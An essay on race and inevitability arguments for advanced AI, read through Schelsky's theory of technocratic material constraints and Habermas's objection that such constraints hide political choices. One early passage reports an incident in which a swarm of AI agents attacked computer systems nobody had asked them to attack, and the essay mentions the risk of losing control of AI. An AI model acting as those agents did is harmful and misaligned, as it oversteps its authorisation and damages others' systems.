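# Race and inevitability arguments for building advanced AI, and the idea of technical necessity

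## What is claimed about AI, and by whom

Many people who build, fund or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe they have little choice. Some think the technology is coming whatever anyone does. Others think a rival, usually China, will build it first unless their own side hurries. On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind, all rivals in building AI, backed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). President Donald Trump responded the next day, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, 2026).

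Both sides measured the safe speed of AI development against a competitor's. The day had begun with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. But Amodei wanted companies in democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied that slowing down just lets adversaries catch up. Trump also disagreed with Amodei about the danger itself, and complained of people "bringing up things that won't happen".

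### Frontier AI and the dispute about speed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer is. General-purpose models can do varied tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and planning an experiment, unlike a model that only plays chess. In the United States the main developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk has made part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that all five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in late September. Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

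Several of these companies want to build AI more capable than today's models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most tasks that people do, and superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among the established firms that openly pursue superintelligence. "Advanced AI" is a looser term that usually covers today's most capable systems and whatever comes next. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "AI", so the phrase in an American government document may refer to ordinary software.

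People disagree about how fast AI should be developed because they see serious risks in both moving fast and slowing down. Amodei argues for slowing down because of two developments in 2026. AI models now do much of the work of building their successors, which has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Many people inside the companies are worried too. Stanciuc counts 1,134 employees of AI developers who signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to pace development. Yet Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, each year of delay would harm people who could have been cured. Investors also stand to lose a great deal of money from a halt, and many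 people consider competition with China a decisive reason not to slow down.

### Three arguments that people run together

The *inevitability argument* is that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides, so trying to prevent it is pointless. Futurists and founders of technology companies make it most often. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company working to automate all jobs, state it especially bluntly in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. They think the inevitable outcome is AI agents that replace human workers entirely, rather than tools that help them.

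The *race argument* is that we must build advanced AI quickly because a rival will otherwise build it first and gain dangerous power. Governments and national-security analysts make it most often, but company heads use it too. On the website for its *AI Action Plan*, the US government says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that the winner will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. Some analysts hold a stronger view, which Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can do AI research by itself, the leader's advantage will grow every month and can be used to build weapons that cheaply neutralise every opponent's defences. A lead of a few months could therefore settle the race permanently. Proponents also assume that the winner can keep control of the AI it has built.

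According to the *replaceability argument*, a person or organisation that declines to do the work changes nothing, because someone else would do it, or makes things worse, because that someone would be less careful. An engineer weighing a job offer might reason this way, as might a company's founder. Barnett and colleagues use the neutral version when they write that the only real choice is to hasten automation themselves or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". Amodei's version is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that he helped to found Anthropic because he believed a careful company could set an example that others would copy, making the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

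Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two. Even if advanced AI is inevitable, that alone is no reason to help build it. Barnett and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they argue separately that full automation is desirable. The race argument is hard to reconcile with a strong belief in inevitability, because racing is worthwhile only if the outcome is still open. It requires only that a particular rival will not stop, not that AI is unstoppable. The replaceability argument could be true of every engineer at a company but not of the company itself, because a manager who closes a project withdraws hundreds of people at once. It could also be true of every company but not of a government.

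People run these arguments together partly because each can serve as a premise for the next. If rivals are racing to build advanced AI, someone will surely succeed, and if someone will surely succeed, my staying out achieves nothing. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this combination to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 declared a coming "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition. Vinge was surer that it would happen than of how. Ten years later he gave three mechanisms that would bring it about. One was competition, because there was so much to gain from superintelligent machines that people would stop at nothing to be first. The paper adds that belief in inevitability reinforces itself, since anyone who expects AI to transform the world has a strong motive to build it before others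 do.

Amodei writes in the second of his two essays that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines a claim about what can happen with a judgement about what should. He gives his reasons in the same sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and building it safely is possible. These reasons mostly support the judgement that a pause is undesirable, but a reader could easily take them as support for the claim that it is infeasible.

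### What it means to call something necessary

All three arguments end in a "must" or a "cannot", and these words have several meanings.

The strictest form of technical necessity comes from physical impossibility, which no vote or treaty can change. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody could have invented the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Similarly, they say nobody could have trained GPT-4 much before 2020, because the computing power did not exist; OpenAI trained it in 2022. Facts like these constrain the order in which inventions can appear, but they do not make anybody build a telescope once the lenses exist.

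Much more often "necessary" means necessary for a given end. To catch the 8.15 train I must leave the house by eight. The "must" is real, but it depends on my wanting that train, and it goes away if I decide to work from home or find out there is a bus. Trump makes a claim of this form in his statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), where he calls it a "national security imperative" for the United States to achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The end is national security, and dominance is the means. Someone who accepts the end can still ask whether a different means would serve it, and how much it would harm other things people want.

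Another kind of constraint comes from what others do. When the front rows at a concert stand up, the people behind them have to stand to see. Soon everyone is standing, with sorer legs and no better view than before. No one person can fix this by sitting down, but the audience could if enough of them agreed to sit and trusted each other to stay seated. Each person therefore faces a real constraint that the group could remove. Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that declines AI will fall far behind the rest. This is the same type of constraint, because how far a nation falls behind depends on what the other nations choose.

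These meanings call for different responses. Nothing can be done about gravity. A person who dislikes what an end requires can look for another means or reconsider the end. Pressure from others calls for an agreement and a way to check that people keep to it, which may be very hard to get. Speakers easily shift from one meaning to another. Barnett and colleagues write that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have fixed civilisation's course. This treats the two as equally firm, but while physical constraints are hard, whether economic incentives are unavoidable depends on laws, taxes and agreements that people make.

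### Technological determinism, technocracy and depoliticisation

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops along a path of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. A person may believe either of these claims without the other. Deterministic predictions about technology are older than computers. Fisher and Severini recall that the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the growth of coal extraction in the 1900s, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later extended a similar law back to the beginning of the universe and called the singularity humanity's destiny.

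Determinism also has weaker forms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers superintelligence likely if it is feasible and present trends continue, but he does not guarantee either condition. Critics have mostly targeted the strong form. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago rejects "total technological determinism" and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. The title compares a fixed technological future to the Calvinist doctrine of predestination, in which God has already decided who will be saved.

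*Technocracy* can mean rule by experts, as when ministers leave a decision to engineers or economists because the subject is beyond them. Fisher and Severini see something of this in AI policy, where political leaders have often deferred to computer scientists and company heads. They think this deference goes too far, because much of the disagreement about AI's future depends on people's views of history, in which computer scientists have no special training. Technocracy can also mean rule by the supposed requirements of technology itself. Experts work out what the technology requires and officials carry it out, so neither group really rules. The German sociologist Helmut Schelsky described a state of this second kind in 1961.

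*Depoliticisation* means taking a matter that could be decided politically out of public decision-making. A parliament that hands interest rates to an independent central bank does this openly, by passing a law that it can later repeal. Calling something necessary is a less visible way to do it. If the United States is in a race, as its government states on its website, then citizens and legislators can still debate how to win, but whether to race is no longer up for debate, and there is no law to repeal or recorded vote to revisit. This doesn't require bad faith, since a person who sincerely believes that there is no alternative will see nothing to vote on.

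### Three questions about the arguments

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued against Schelsky that supposed technical constraints hide choices about how people want to live. Their dispute was about the post-war state, and it may or may not apply to a contest between companies and superpowers over AI. One question, then, is whether the inevitability, race and replaceability arguments appeal to technical necessity or persuade for some other reason, such as fear of a rival. Another is whether their premises are true, namely that no one can stop a technology this useful, that China is racing, and that a careful developer's absence would leave AI development to careless ones. The last is how the arguments affect democratic choice over AI's pace and direction.

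Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if China is racing as hard as it can, Americans still have to decide how much risk of losing control of AI they will accept to stay ahead.

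## Schelsky's theory of material constraints

Helmut Schelsky thought that modern states were losing the ability to make decisions of this kind. Link's *Wissenschaftshistorische Anmerkungen zu Helmut Schelskys Rechtssoziologie* describes Schelsky (1912–1984) as one of the most important sociologists in West Germany in the 1950s and 1960s. On 15 March 1961 he lectured to a research association in North Rhine-Westphalia on "Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation" (Man in Scientific Civilisation). He was mainly interested in what science and technology do to people and used the state as an illustration, but the later debate focused on that illustration.

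Schelsky built his theory around the *material constraint* (Sachzwang), a circumstance said to leave only one reasonable course of action, so that nothing remains for politics to decide. The German word is older than his theory and dates from the 1920s (August 2021, *Technologisches Regieren*).

### How means come to determine ends

Schelsky began with his teacher Arnold Gehlen's idea that humans are deficient animals, who make clothes and weapons because they have no fur or claws. On that view technology is a set of tools, and whoever holds a tool decides what to do with it. Schelsky thought this no longer held, and Haring's *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs* reconstructs his reasons. Modern engineers break a thing or an activity down into elements that do not occur in that form in nature, then recombine them in whatever way works best. This is no longer confined to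 machines, since Schelsky also counted psychology and the theory of organisation as "human techniques", which specialists could use to rebuild a workplace or a person's habits for greater efficiency. Because all this work is judged by efficiency, he expected it to converge on what he called, in English, the "scientifically best one way" of doing anything.

People therefore live in a world they have built, one that keeps creating new problems for them. Cars get them to work faster but also bring traffic jams, accidents and suburbs that nobody can reach without a car. The remedies are motorways, traffic lights and road-safety psychology. Schelsky held that every technical success immediately becomes a social and psychological problem, which by its nature permits only another technical solution. He called this cycle the "inner law" of scientific civilisation.

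In Schelsky's cycle, the means determine the ends, because the means already in use settle which problems come up and which answers are available. This reverses the order in which someone who is cold decides to get warm and then buys a stove. In his view, technical possibilities force people to apply them. A government can still plan a single project but not the direction of society, because nobody can foresee the next round of problems. Haring stresses that Schelsky still saw technology as human work rather than an alien power, and people as submitting to constraints of their own making.

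### A state in which nobody rules

Large technical systems need coordination, and the state takes on that role. August traces this idea to the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who argued that the state spreads technology by coordinating it and in the process turns into a machine that officials only have to maintain. Schelsky called the result the *technical state*, whose actions follow from the requirements of its technical means rather than from political will. He redefined the sovereign as whoever commands the most effective scientific and technical means in use in a society.

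In Schelsky's theory, politicians have less and less to decide as science improves. If science has found the best way to do something, a minister who prefers another way is mistaken. Schelsky's statesman is an analyst and planner who puts solutions into practice. In the long run experts replace the politicians, but they don't decide anything either. "Nobody 'rules' here any more", Schelsky said; an apparatus is running, and it has to be operated properly. The American writer James Burnham had predicted that managers would replace owners and politicians as the ruling class. Schelsky drew on Burnham but expected no ruling class at all. Haring thinks Schelsky avoided the word "technocracy" because he was not describing a form of rule.

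Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, quotes in full Schelsky's passage on the consequence for democracy, from page 453 of the 1965 reprint. Schelsky argues that democracy loses its "classical substance" because requirements that people themselves produce through science and work replace the political will of the people. No parliament can enact such requirements, and no party can hold them as a creed. The old institutions remain as empty husks. The government administers what is necessary, parliament checks that it has done so objectively, and the people become an object of the state's techniques. Politicians keep the minor job of persuading citizens to go along. Hacke (2011), in *Stuttgart 21*, quotes Schelsky's remark that this change requires only the growing use of scientific techniques, not a revolution, constitutional amendment or ideological conversion.

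Schelsky's model described where he thought things were heading. He considered West Germany still a "state of interest groups", in which parties and lobbies pursued particular interests. Scientists had also not yet found the one best way, so experts wrote rival reports and politicians could choose between them, though he expected that choice to shrink.

Readers disagreed about whether Schelsky welcomed the prospect. Some suspected him of bringing back the authoritarian state in the name of freedom from ideology, while others thought he was only diagnosing a trend. Haring reads the model as a dystopia, but she also notes that Schelsky blamed interest groups for obstructing the common good, which makes sense only if the technically efficient solution is the right one. August reports that by 1975 Schelsky had changed his mind and was warning of a "priestly rule" by scientists. That is a different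 theory from the earlier one, in which nobody ruled.

### A breeder reactor in Schelsky's terms

West Germany's nuclear programme shows how the steps fit together. The state promoted nuclear power to supply electricity, and factories and households came to depend on it. The reactors also produced spent fuel, which contains plutonium and stays dangerous for many thousands of years. One remedy was to extract the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which the electricity companies began to build at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. The plutonium then needed a use, and a fast breeder reactor, such as the one at Kalkar on the lower Rhine, can run on it and make more of it from uranium. But people can also make bombs from plutonium, so the plants and convoys needed guards and surveillance. Many people living nearby were frightened, and Schelsky saw fear as one more problem for specialists, in this case opinion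 researchers and psychologists.

This chain can lead to a plutonium economy even if nobody wants one. At each step, a minister asks the experts which solution works best and approves it, and parliament checks the figures. This is a quite convincing description of how large programmes grow.

Schelsky's theory fails as a prediction, because West Germany had the technical means but was not forced to use them. Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but it never went into operation. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the licence, and the federal government gave up the project in 1991. The electricity companies had already abandoned the Wackersdorf plant in 1989. Greven named both plants while their fate was still open, and correctly insisted that no inherent law of technology would decide it.

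Schelsky could have answered that such refusals never last. Haring imagines him saying this about embryonic stem cells, which German law restricted on ethical grounds and later restricted somewhat less. The answer is hard to refute because every refusal can count as a delay. This also makes it of little use, since it doesn't predict whether a delay will last five years or a hundred, which is most of what matters to someone who has to live next to the reactor.

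### Rivalry between states

Rivalry between states is not part of Schelsky's mechanism, although he spoke in the middle of the Cold War, five months before the Berlin Wall went up, when an arms race would have been the obvious example of a constraint that no government chose. In his theory, the pressure comes from a society's own technical world and would be just as strong if there were only one state. In the passage that Greven quotes, relations between states appear only in a list of things that the new civilisation changes, next to legitimacy and reason of state. Neither Haring's reconstruction nor August's contains a step at which one state acts because another might get ahead. Schelsky's definition of sovereignty may sound competitive, but it concerns the means in use within a society.

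Other writers on technocracy did discuss competition or arms. Haring finds that earlier advocates of rule by experts, such as the French count Henri de Saint-Simon, justified it partly on the grounds that experts contribute to national prosperity and competitiveness. Greven calls weapons technology the decisive force behind technical development in the twentieth century, but he uses this point against Schelsky. He argues that asking who gains from a weapons programme reveals material interests that prevailed over other interests, rather than a law of technology.

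Schelsky's theory therefore has less in common with today's race argument than the shared language of necessity suggests. An agreement that both sides kept would end a race, but every government that signed it would still face Schelsky's constraint at home. His theory is closer to the inevitability argument, although Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on economic incentives, while Schelsky's cycle does not depend on a market.

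### The technocracy debate

Hacke groups Schelsky with Gehlen, the sociologist Hans Freyer and the constitutional lawyer Ernst Forsthoff as technocratic conservatives. They had belonged to the radical right between the wars and involved themselves with National Socialism. After 1945 they gave up on national revolution but kept their distrust of liberalism and democracy. They hoped that technology would supply the stability earlier conservatives had looked for in religion and tradition. Gehlen had examined the social psychology of industrial society in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957). In *Der Staat der Industriegesellschaft*, Forsthoff (1971) called the Federal Republic the paradigm of the state in industrial society, because the conditions of its founding had opened it to the effects of industry far more than most modern states.

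Unlike Schelsky, Ellul had been in the French Resistance, and he hoped that active Christians might still overcome the dehumanising effects of technology. Schelsky quoted him at length but, as August notes, left out Ellul's constant references to totalitarianism.

The theory suited its time, when governments were hiring economists and planners, and Germans watched the experts around President Kennedy and in de Gaulle's France with a mixture of envy and worry. In the 1960s young left-wing social scientists, including Claus Offe and Dieter Senghaas, took up the subject. According to Greven, they turned it into an argument about whether West Germany, which seemed to them rigid and backward-looking, could become more democratic. Habermas made his objection about hidden choices in the same debate. By 1973 the philosopher Hans Lenk had counted twelve substantially different interpretations of the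 development that Schelsky had described.

The French political scientist Jean Meynaud offered a rival explanation. He agreed that experts were gaining influence, but wrote that technicians "are not conspiring to seize power". He argued that politicians who led badly and citizens who took no interest were handing it to them. Evidence that experts have gained influence fits both accounts, but only Meynaud's implies that elected representatives can take the power back whenever they are willing to do the work.

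### Whether there is one best way

The theory depends on there being a "scientifically best one way" to do something. If there are two good ways, somebody has to choose between them, and that choice is political. Greven, following Lenk and the philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl, objects that engineers usually have several workable solutions, even to very simple problems. For example, a country can reprocess spent nuclear fuel or store it as it is.

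Schelsky anticipated this in his account of the rival expert reports, where he argued that experts disagree because science is immature and will disagree less as it improves. This is plausible where they disagree about facts. But suppose, to take invented figures, that one reactor costs two billion marks and has a one in a million chance of a serious accident each year, while another costs three billion and has a chance of one in ten million. Even if physics could establish these figures exactly, somebody would still have to decide whether the extra safety was worth a billion marks.

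Calling a solution technically "best" can also conceal a commercial judgement. Greven thinks that social scientists who write about technical rationality often read an economic calculation into it without noticing, so the solution that looks technically best is actually the most profitable one under present conditions. Wackersdorf supports his view, since the companies abandoned it when reprocessing in France proved cheaper. They were constrained by price, which depends partly on laws, taxes and rules about who pays for an accident.

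In Haring's summary, Martin Greiffenhagen, another participant in the debate, argued that a decision looks objectively rational only within a "homogeneous social space", where people already share the relevant values. A village that wants jobs may see no alternative to a power station, while the next village, which wants to keep its river clean, sees several. Greiffenhagen doubted that modern societies could ever be so homogeneous.

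### Conflicts over values and distribution

Greven's broadest objection is that Schelsky misunderstood politics. Engineers can compare two machines by the energy they use, but there is no similar measure for comparing people's values. Every society has to decide which values will bind everyone, and it also redistributes some of what it produces. People will fight about both while goods are scarce. Greven found no argument in the literature on the technical state that modern technology had ended these conflicts. He lists questions that West Germans were arguing about, such as abortion, membership of NATO, recognition of East Germany and grants for schoolchildren, and asks how anyone could think that technology settles them. He says that even the dominance of the car came from a mixture of social values and political decisions.

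Greven also rejects Schelsky's picture of democracy before technology supposedly emptied it of substance. Schelsky wrote of a single popular will. In Greven's view, democracy had always been a process in which people with different convictions and interests try to advance them, and it continues as long as they differ.

Schelsky announced the end of politics without explaining why people would stop quarrelling over their shares of scarce goods. Lenin had at least offered an explanation. Lübbe (1998), in *Technokratie. Politische und wirtschaftliche Schicksale einer philosophischen Idee*, defines technocracy as the idea of abolishing politics by setting up a rule of objective laws, and finds the idea in Lenin's plan for communism. Lenin expected the state to wither away only after industry had produced so much that people could simply take what they needed, and he summed this up in his slogan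 about Soviet power plus electrification. The Soviet Union never came near such abundance.

Greven argues that people found the theory convincing, despite its weakness, because it looks true from outside. Ordinary citizens see decisions that they had no part in and cannot change. The people who make the decisions know that they argued and bargained, but it suits them to present the result as the only proper solution. (Greven thought radical opponents of technology did something similar.) He goes too far when he says that political questions have no right or wrong answers, only outcomes that benefit some people more than others. Whether a reactor's containment would survive an accident is part of a political question, and it has a right answer. Still, he explains why the sense of constraint is strongest among people who are furthest from the decision, which Schelsky could not do.

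Hacke describes a later case that partly supports Schelsky. In October 2006 the parliament of Baden-Württemberg approved Stuttgart 21, a huge railway project, by 115 votes to 15. Hacke has the impression that those involved believed they were carrying out an anonymous constraint, much as politicians do in Schelsky's theory. But the "one best way" was the only one left because people had excluded critical expert opinions from the start and never given alternative plans a hearing. Large numbers of citizens then protested, though in a technical state they should have had neither reason nor opportunity to do so.

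### Lübbe's defence of expertise

The most defensible conservative position keeps much of what Schelsky observed but gives up his conclusion. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe treated an order governed by material constraints as only a thought model. As Hacke summarises his view, science and planning do shape politics, and specialists do draw up the plans, but the decision to carry out a plan remains political. Experts in a democracy have to win people's consent like everybody else, and voters judge by common sense. On this view, physicists could say what the Kalkar reactor would cost and how it might fail, but others had to decide whether to switch it on.

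Much of Schelsky's description still holds after this correction, because it does not require a state in which nobody rules. Hacke grants that the expanding welfare state of Schelsky's day seemed to have no alternative, that steering it depended on ever more complicated conditions, and that citizens could see less and less room to take part. In *Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates*, Schäfers (1987) thought the theory still useful for drawing attention to changes in the state's sovereignty and to the fascination of technology, which helps technical projects win acceptance.

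Hacke complains that Lübbe mostly restates what the constitution already provides. The members of parliament in Stuttgart did vote, as Lübbe would have wished, on a plan that experts had prepared. Such a political decision is worth little if those who vote on it never see the alternatives.

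## Habermas's objection that the constraints hide choices

Jürgen Habermas thought that a vote is democratic only if people can first argue about what they are voting on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, he belonged to the second generation of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Marx. He answered Schelsky in two essays. In "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", from the early 1960s, he compared ways experts and politicians can work together. In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), he tried to explain why people come to believe that technology leaves them no choice.

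### Three models of expert advice

In what Habermas called the *decisionistic* model, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, politicians choose the goals and experts work out how to achieve them. If a coastal town keeps flooding, for example, the council might decide to protect the harbour, and engineers would work out how. On this view, experts can say what a goal will require and whether it conflicts with other goals, but nobody can prove by argument that it is the right goal, so somebody has to decide. Lübbe's defence of expertise is close to this model.

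In Schelsky's *technocratic* model, the engineers calculate the best flood defence and the council approves it. The council still seems to be in charge, but it has nothing to add to the calculation.

Habermas preferred a third model, which he called *pragmatistic* after American pragmatist philosophers such as John Dewey. In this model, discussion between the residents and the engineers changes both the town's goal and the engineers' research. The engineers report that a wall high enough to protect the harbour would bury the beach. The residents, who had taken the beach for granted, realise that they care about it more than the harbour. They ask whether the harbour could move, and the engineers study this option, which they would otherwise have ignored.

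This conversation has to include the public as well as the council and its advisers. In both of the other models, citizens do little more than approve or reject their leaders every few years. Habermas also thought Weber gave up too early on reasoning about goals. People do give each other reasons for wanting a beach, and sometimes they change their minds.

Voskuhl (2014), in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age*, cites the historian Matthew Specter's finding that the political campaigns of atomic scientists became Habermas's model for how scientists could challenge technocracy. In 1957, eighteen leading West German physicists publicly opposed nuclear weapons for the West German army and refused to help make them. They used their expert knowledge of what such weapons do to start a public argument about whether the country should have them.

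Habermas admitted that the conditions for his pragmatistic model were mostly missing. Much research was secret or served the military, and most citizens took little part in political debate. The model is therefore a better description of how decisions should be made than of how West Germans made them.

### Technical and practical questions

Habermas made two objections to the technocratic model. He argued that technical progress only seems to drive itself, because people do not examine the interests that drive it. He also argued that the methods that answer technical questions cannot answer practical ones.

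Habermas distinguishes *technical questions*, about which means best reach a given end, from *practical questions*, about which ends to pursue and how to live together. Voskuhl points out that "practical" in English often means down-to-earth or expedient, which is close to what Habermas meant by "technical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces his usage to Aristotle's contrast between *techne*, the skill of making things, and *praxis*, the conduct of life among other people.

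Which drug lowers blood pressure most is a technical question that researchers can answer with a good trial. Whether a health service should buy that drug or employ more dentists is a practical question. Trial results and budgets are relevant to it, but no trial can determine how to weigh preventing strokes against preventing toothache.

An economist could object that researchers can still measure this by asking people how much they would pay to avoid each outcome. They can then add up the answers and recommend whatever people value most. This is often useful, and Habermas's distinction is less sharp than he suggested. But such a survey takes people's wishes as given, and somebody has to decide whether a rich person's willingness to pay should count for more than a poor person's. It also leaves out how people in the flooded town found out what they wanted, which was by learning what was possible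 and talking about it.

### Work and interaction

The two types of question correspond to two types of action, which Habermas (1968), in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?*, calls work and interaction. *Work*, or purposive-rational action, pursues a given end. It includes instrumental action, which follows rules based on knowledge of how things behave, as a carpenter does, and strategic action, which means choosing well between possible moves, as a chess player does. *Interaction*, or communicative action, follows shared norms that tell people what they may expect of each other. At least two people must understand and recognise such a norm.

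The two types of rule differ in what happens to people who break them. A baker who leaves out the yeast gets flat bread, whatever anyone thinks. A German shopkeeper who opens on a Sunday may get a fine under a law that legislators can change. In Habermas's terms, failure is built into breaking a technical rule, while only convention connects a broken norm with its punishment. We can test any supposed constraint by asking what happens to people who ignore it and whether somebody imposes that consequence on them.

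Every society needs both purposive-rational action and a framework of norms. Habermas pictured the economy and the state administration as areas where purposive-rational action dominates, embedded in that wider framework. He thought technocrats wanted to treat the framework itself as a machine to be adjusted, though he granted that nobody had even begun to achieve this.

The essay is also a reply to Herbert Marcuse, an older member of the Frankfurt School, who thought that domination was built into modern technology and that a freer society might need a different science. Habermas disagreed, following Gehlen, Schelsky's teacher, who saw the history of technology as a gradual transfer of human functions to tools and machines, beginning with the hands and legs and ending with the brain. Habermas saw no alternative to technology of this general kind as long as people live by working. He therefore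 accepted part of the conservatives' account of technology, although he was their best-known critic.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks Habermas accepted too much. If technology is just the neutral pursuit of ends, nobody can criticise the values that designers build into particular machines. For example, an office program that counts every typist's keystrokes reflects a decision about how to treat typists. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, accepts this criticism but thinks Habermas's theory can survive it. People everywhere have an interest in controlling their surroundings, but an employer can also have a particular interest in one design. Habermas's mistake, in Oraldi's view, was to equate technology with technical rationality. The correction seems right, and it fits Habermas's own claim that social interests help determine what technical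 progress is for.

### How interests disappear from view

Habermas's central claim in answer to Schelsky is that social interests still determine "the direction, the functions and the pace" of technical progress. He makes it on page 506 of the German essay, published in the journal *Man and World*, and again on page 35 of *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (1983), the English translation of a lecture he gave in Yugoslavia in 1968. A note to the German essay attributes the opposite view to Schelsky, Ellul and Gehlen.

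If interests still control technical progress, Habermas has to explain why it looks independent of them. He argues that these interests have come to shape the social system so thoroughly that they look like an interest in simply keeping it going. Two arrangements stay out of discussion: private investment for profit, and the state's distribution of enough benefits to keep people loyal. Once everyone treats these as fixed, science and technology, on which economic growth really does depend, seem to be the only things that change independently. Politics then seems to have no task except to provide what technical progress requires.

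Similarly, a couple who never discuss where to live may find that they need a car, then a second car, and then a bigger garage. Each purchase is necessary if they stay in the same house, but they could have moved instead.

Habermas thought that two changes since the late nineteenth century had made this easier. Governments had begun to manage the economy to prevent crises, and industry and the military had joined research and technology into one system. The aim of politics became to avoid breakdowns or, as he put it in the lecture, "just to keep the system going". Earlier rulers had to justify themselves by some idea of a good life, even a self-serving one, but a government that promises growth, welfare and secure jobs can present its work as technical tasks.

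Technical tasks do not require public discussion, and discussion could even get in the way, since people might question the arrangements that make the tasks look purely technical. This is why Habermas thought that the new politics required depoliticisation. But a democracy has to give its citizens some reason to leave such matters alone, and the belief that technology determines policy provides one. If there is only one reasonable course, it makes sense for citizens to choose between teams of managers and otherwise take no part in policy.

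### Why he called the belief an ideology

Marxists use *ideology* to mean a set of beliefs that supports existing power by hiding something about it. Their standard example is the idea that a worker and an employer make a free and equal bargain. Marx argued that this idea hid the fact that a worker without property has to work for some employer.

Habermas thought the belief in technical necessity was "less ideological" than the belief in a fair bargain between workers and employers in one respect, because it involves fewer false promises. People are told to expect more money and more free time, and in the 1960s West Germans mostly got them. That also makes the belief harder to attack. Workers who were promised a fair bargain could object that their wages were unfair, but a promise of growth gives people no standard of justice to appeal to. In the lecture, he says the system satisfies people's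 interest in goods and shorter hours while suppressing their interest in taking part in the decisions on which their lives depend.

Habermas thought that people could still publicly discuss what they wanted to have, but seldom discussed how they would like to live once they knew what ways of living were possible. He rejected Schelsky's claim that technical possibilities force people to apply them. He held that the question is which possibilities people can want, and he refused to answer it in advance for everybody else.

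He returned to the subject during the euro crisis, after Angela Merkel's government had defended rescue measures as *alternativlos* (without alternative). In *The Lure of Technocracy*, he attacked the way European leaders and officials were running the crisis. Boston Review's review of the book, which has the same title, describes his target as any political arrangement that refers only to itself and is insulated from the public. By then, such criticism was directed mainly at the political right. Habermas did not conclude that countries should retreat behind their borders. He thought democracy was possible above the level of the nation state, so countries did not have to choose between leaving the European Union and obeying its experts.

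### When a convenient constraint is real

A person can profit from citing a real constraint. A builder who says your roof needs replacing wants the job, but the roof may still be rotten, and someone has to inspect it to find out. A speaker's interest in a claim of necessity is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't justify rejecting it.

Habermas partly allowed for this when he granted that growth depends on technical progress. He objected that this dependence binds a government only while certain arrangements stay fixed. The objection is strong against Schelsky, who claimed that nothing remained to decide, but weaker against a finance minister who says that changing the arrangements is possible and would ruin the country. Answering the minister would require estimating what the alternatives cost, which Habermas's essay does not do.

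His account of the interests is also vague. He thought they no longer belonged clearly to one class, because most people had some stake in keeping the system stable. He insisted that they remained tied to a structure of privilege, since an interest that belonged to no living person would make no sense. Still, the interests he describes are nearly anonymous, which is odd given that he criticized anonymous constraints. Greven's approach of asking who gains from a particular weapon or motorway is easier to apply.

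Habermas said in a note that he knew of no empirical studies of how widely this ideology had spread and had to extrapolate from other surveys. He also hoped that student protest might eventually bring down the system by exposing its weak legitimacy, but it didn't. But West Germans argued fiercely about nuclear power in the following years, and the breeder reactor at Kalkar never ran. There were choices to make, as Habermas had said, but people could resist the belief that hid them more easily than he had feared.

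### Greven's charge against the later theory

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas divided society into "system" and "lifeworld". The system is the economy and the administration. *Constitutional state and democracy* explains that money and bureaucratic power coordinate what people do there, without relying on moral commitments. If the price of coffee doubles, people buy less of it without anyone having to persuade them. The lifeworld is the part of society where people have to understand one another, as in families, friendships and public debate.

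Greven mockingly calls this a "doctrine of two kingdoms", after Luther's distinction between God's spiritual and worldly rule. He charges that Habermas left one of the kingdoms, the system, to Schelsky by treating its instrumental action without rulers as a product of social evolution that nobody may question any longer. Greven includes Marcuse in the charge. He thinks both men, despite criticizing the conservatives, kept the old hope that domination would end once scarcity had gone. Habermas added the hope that free discussion would settle conflicts over values.

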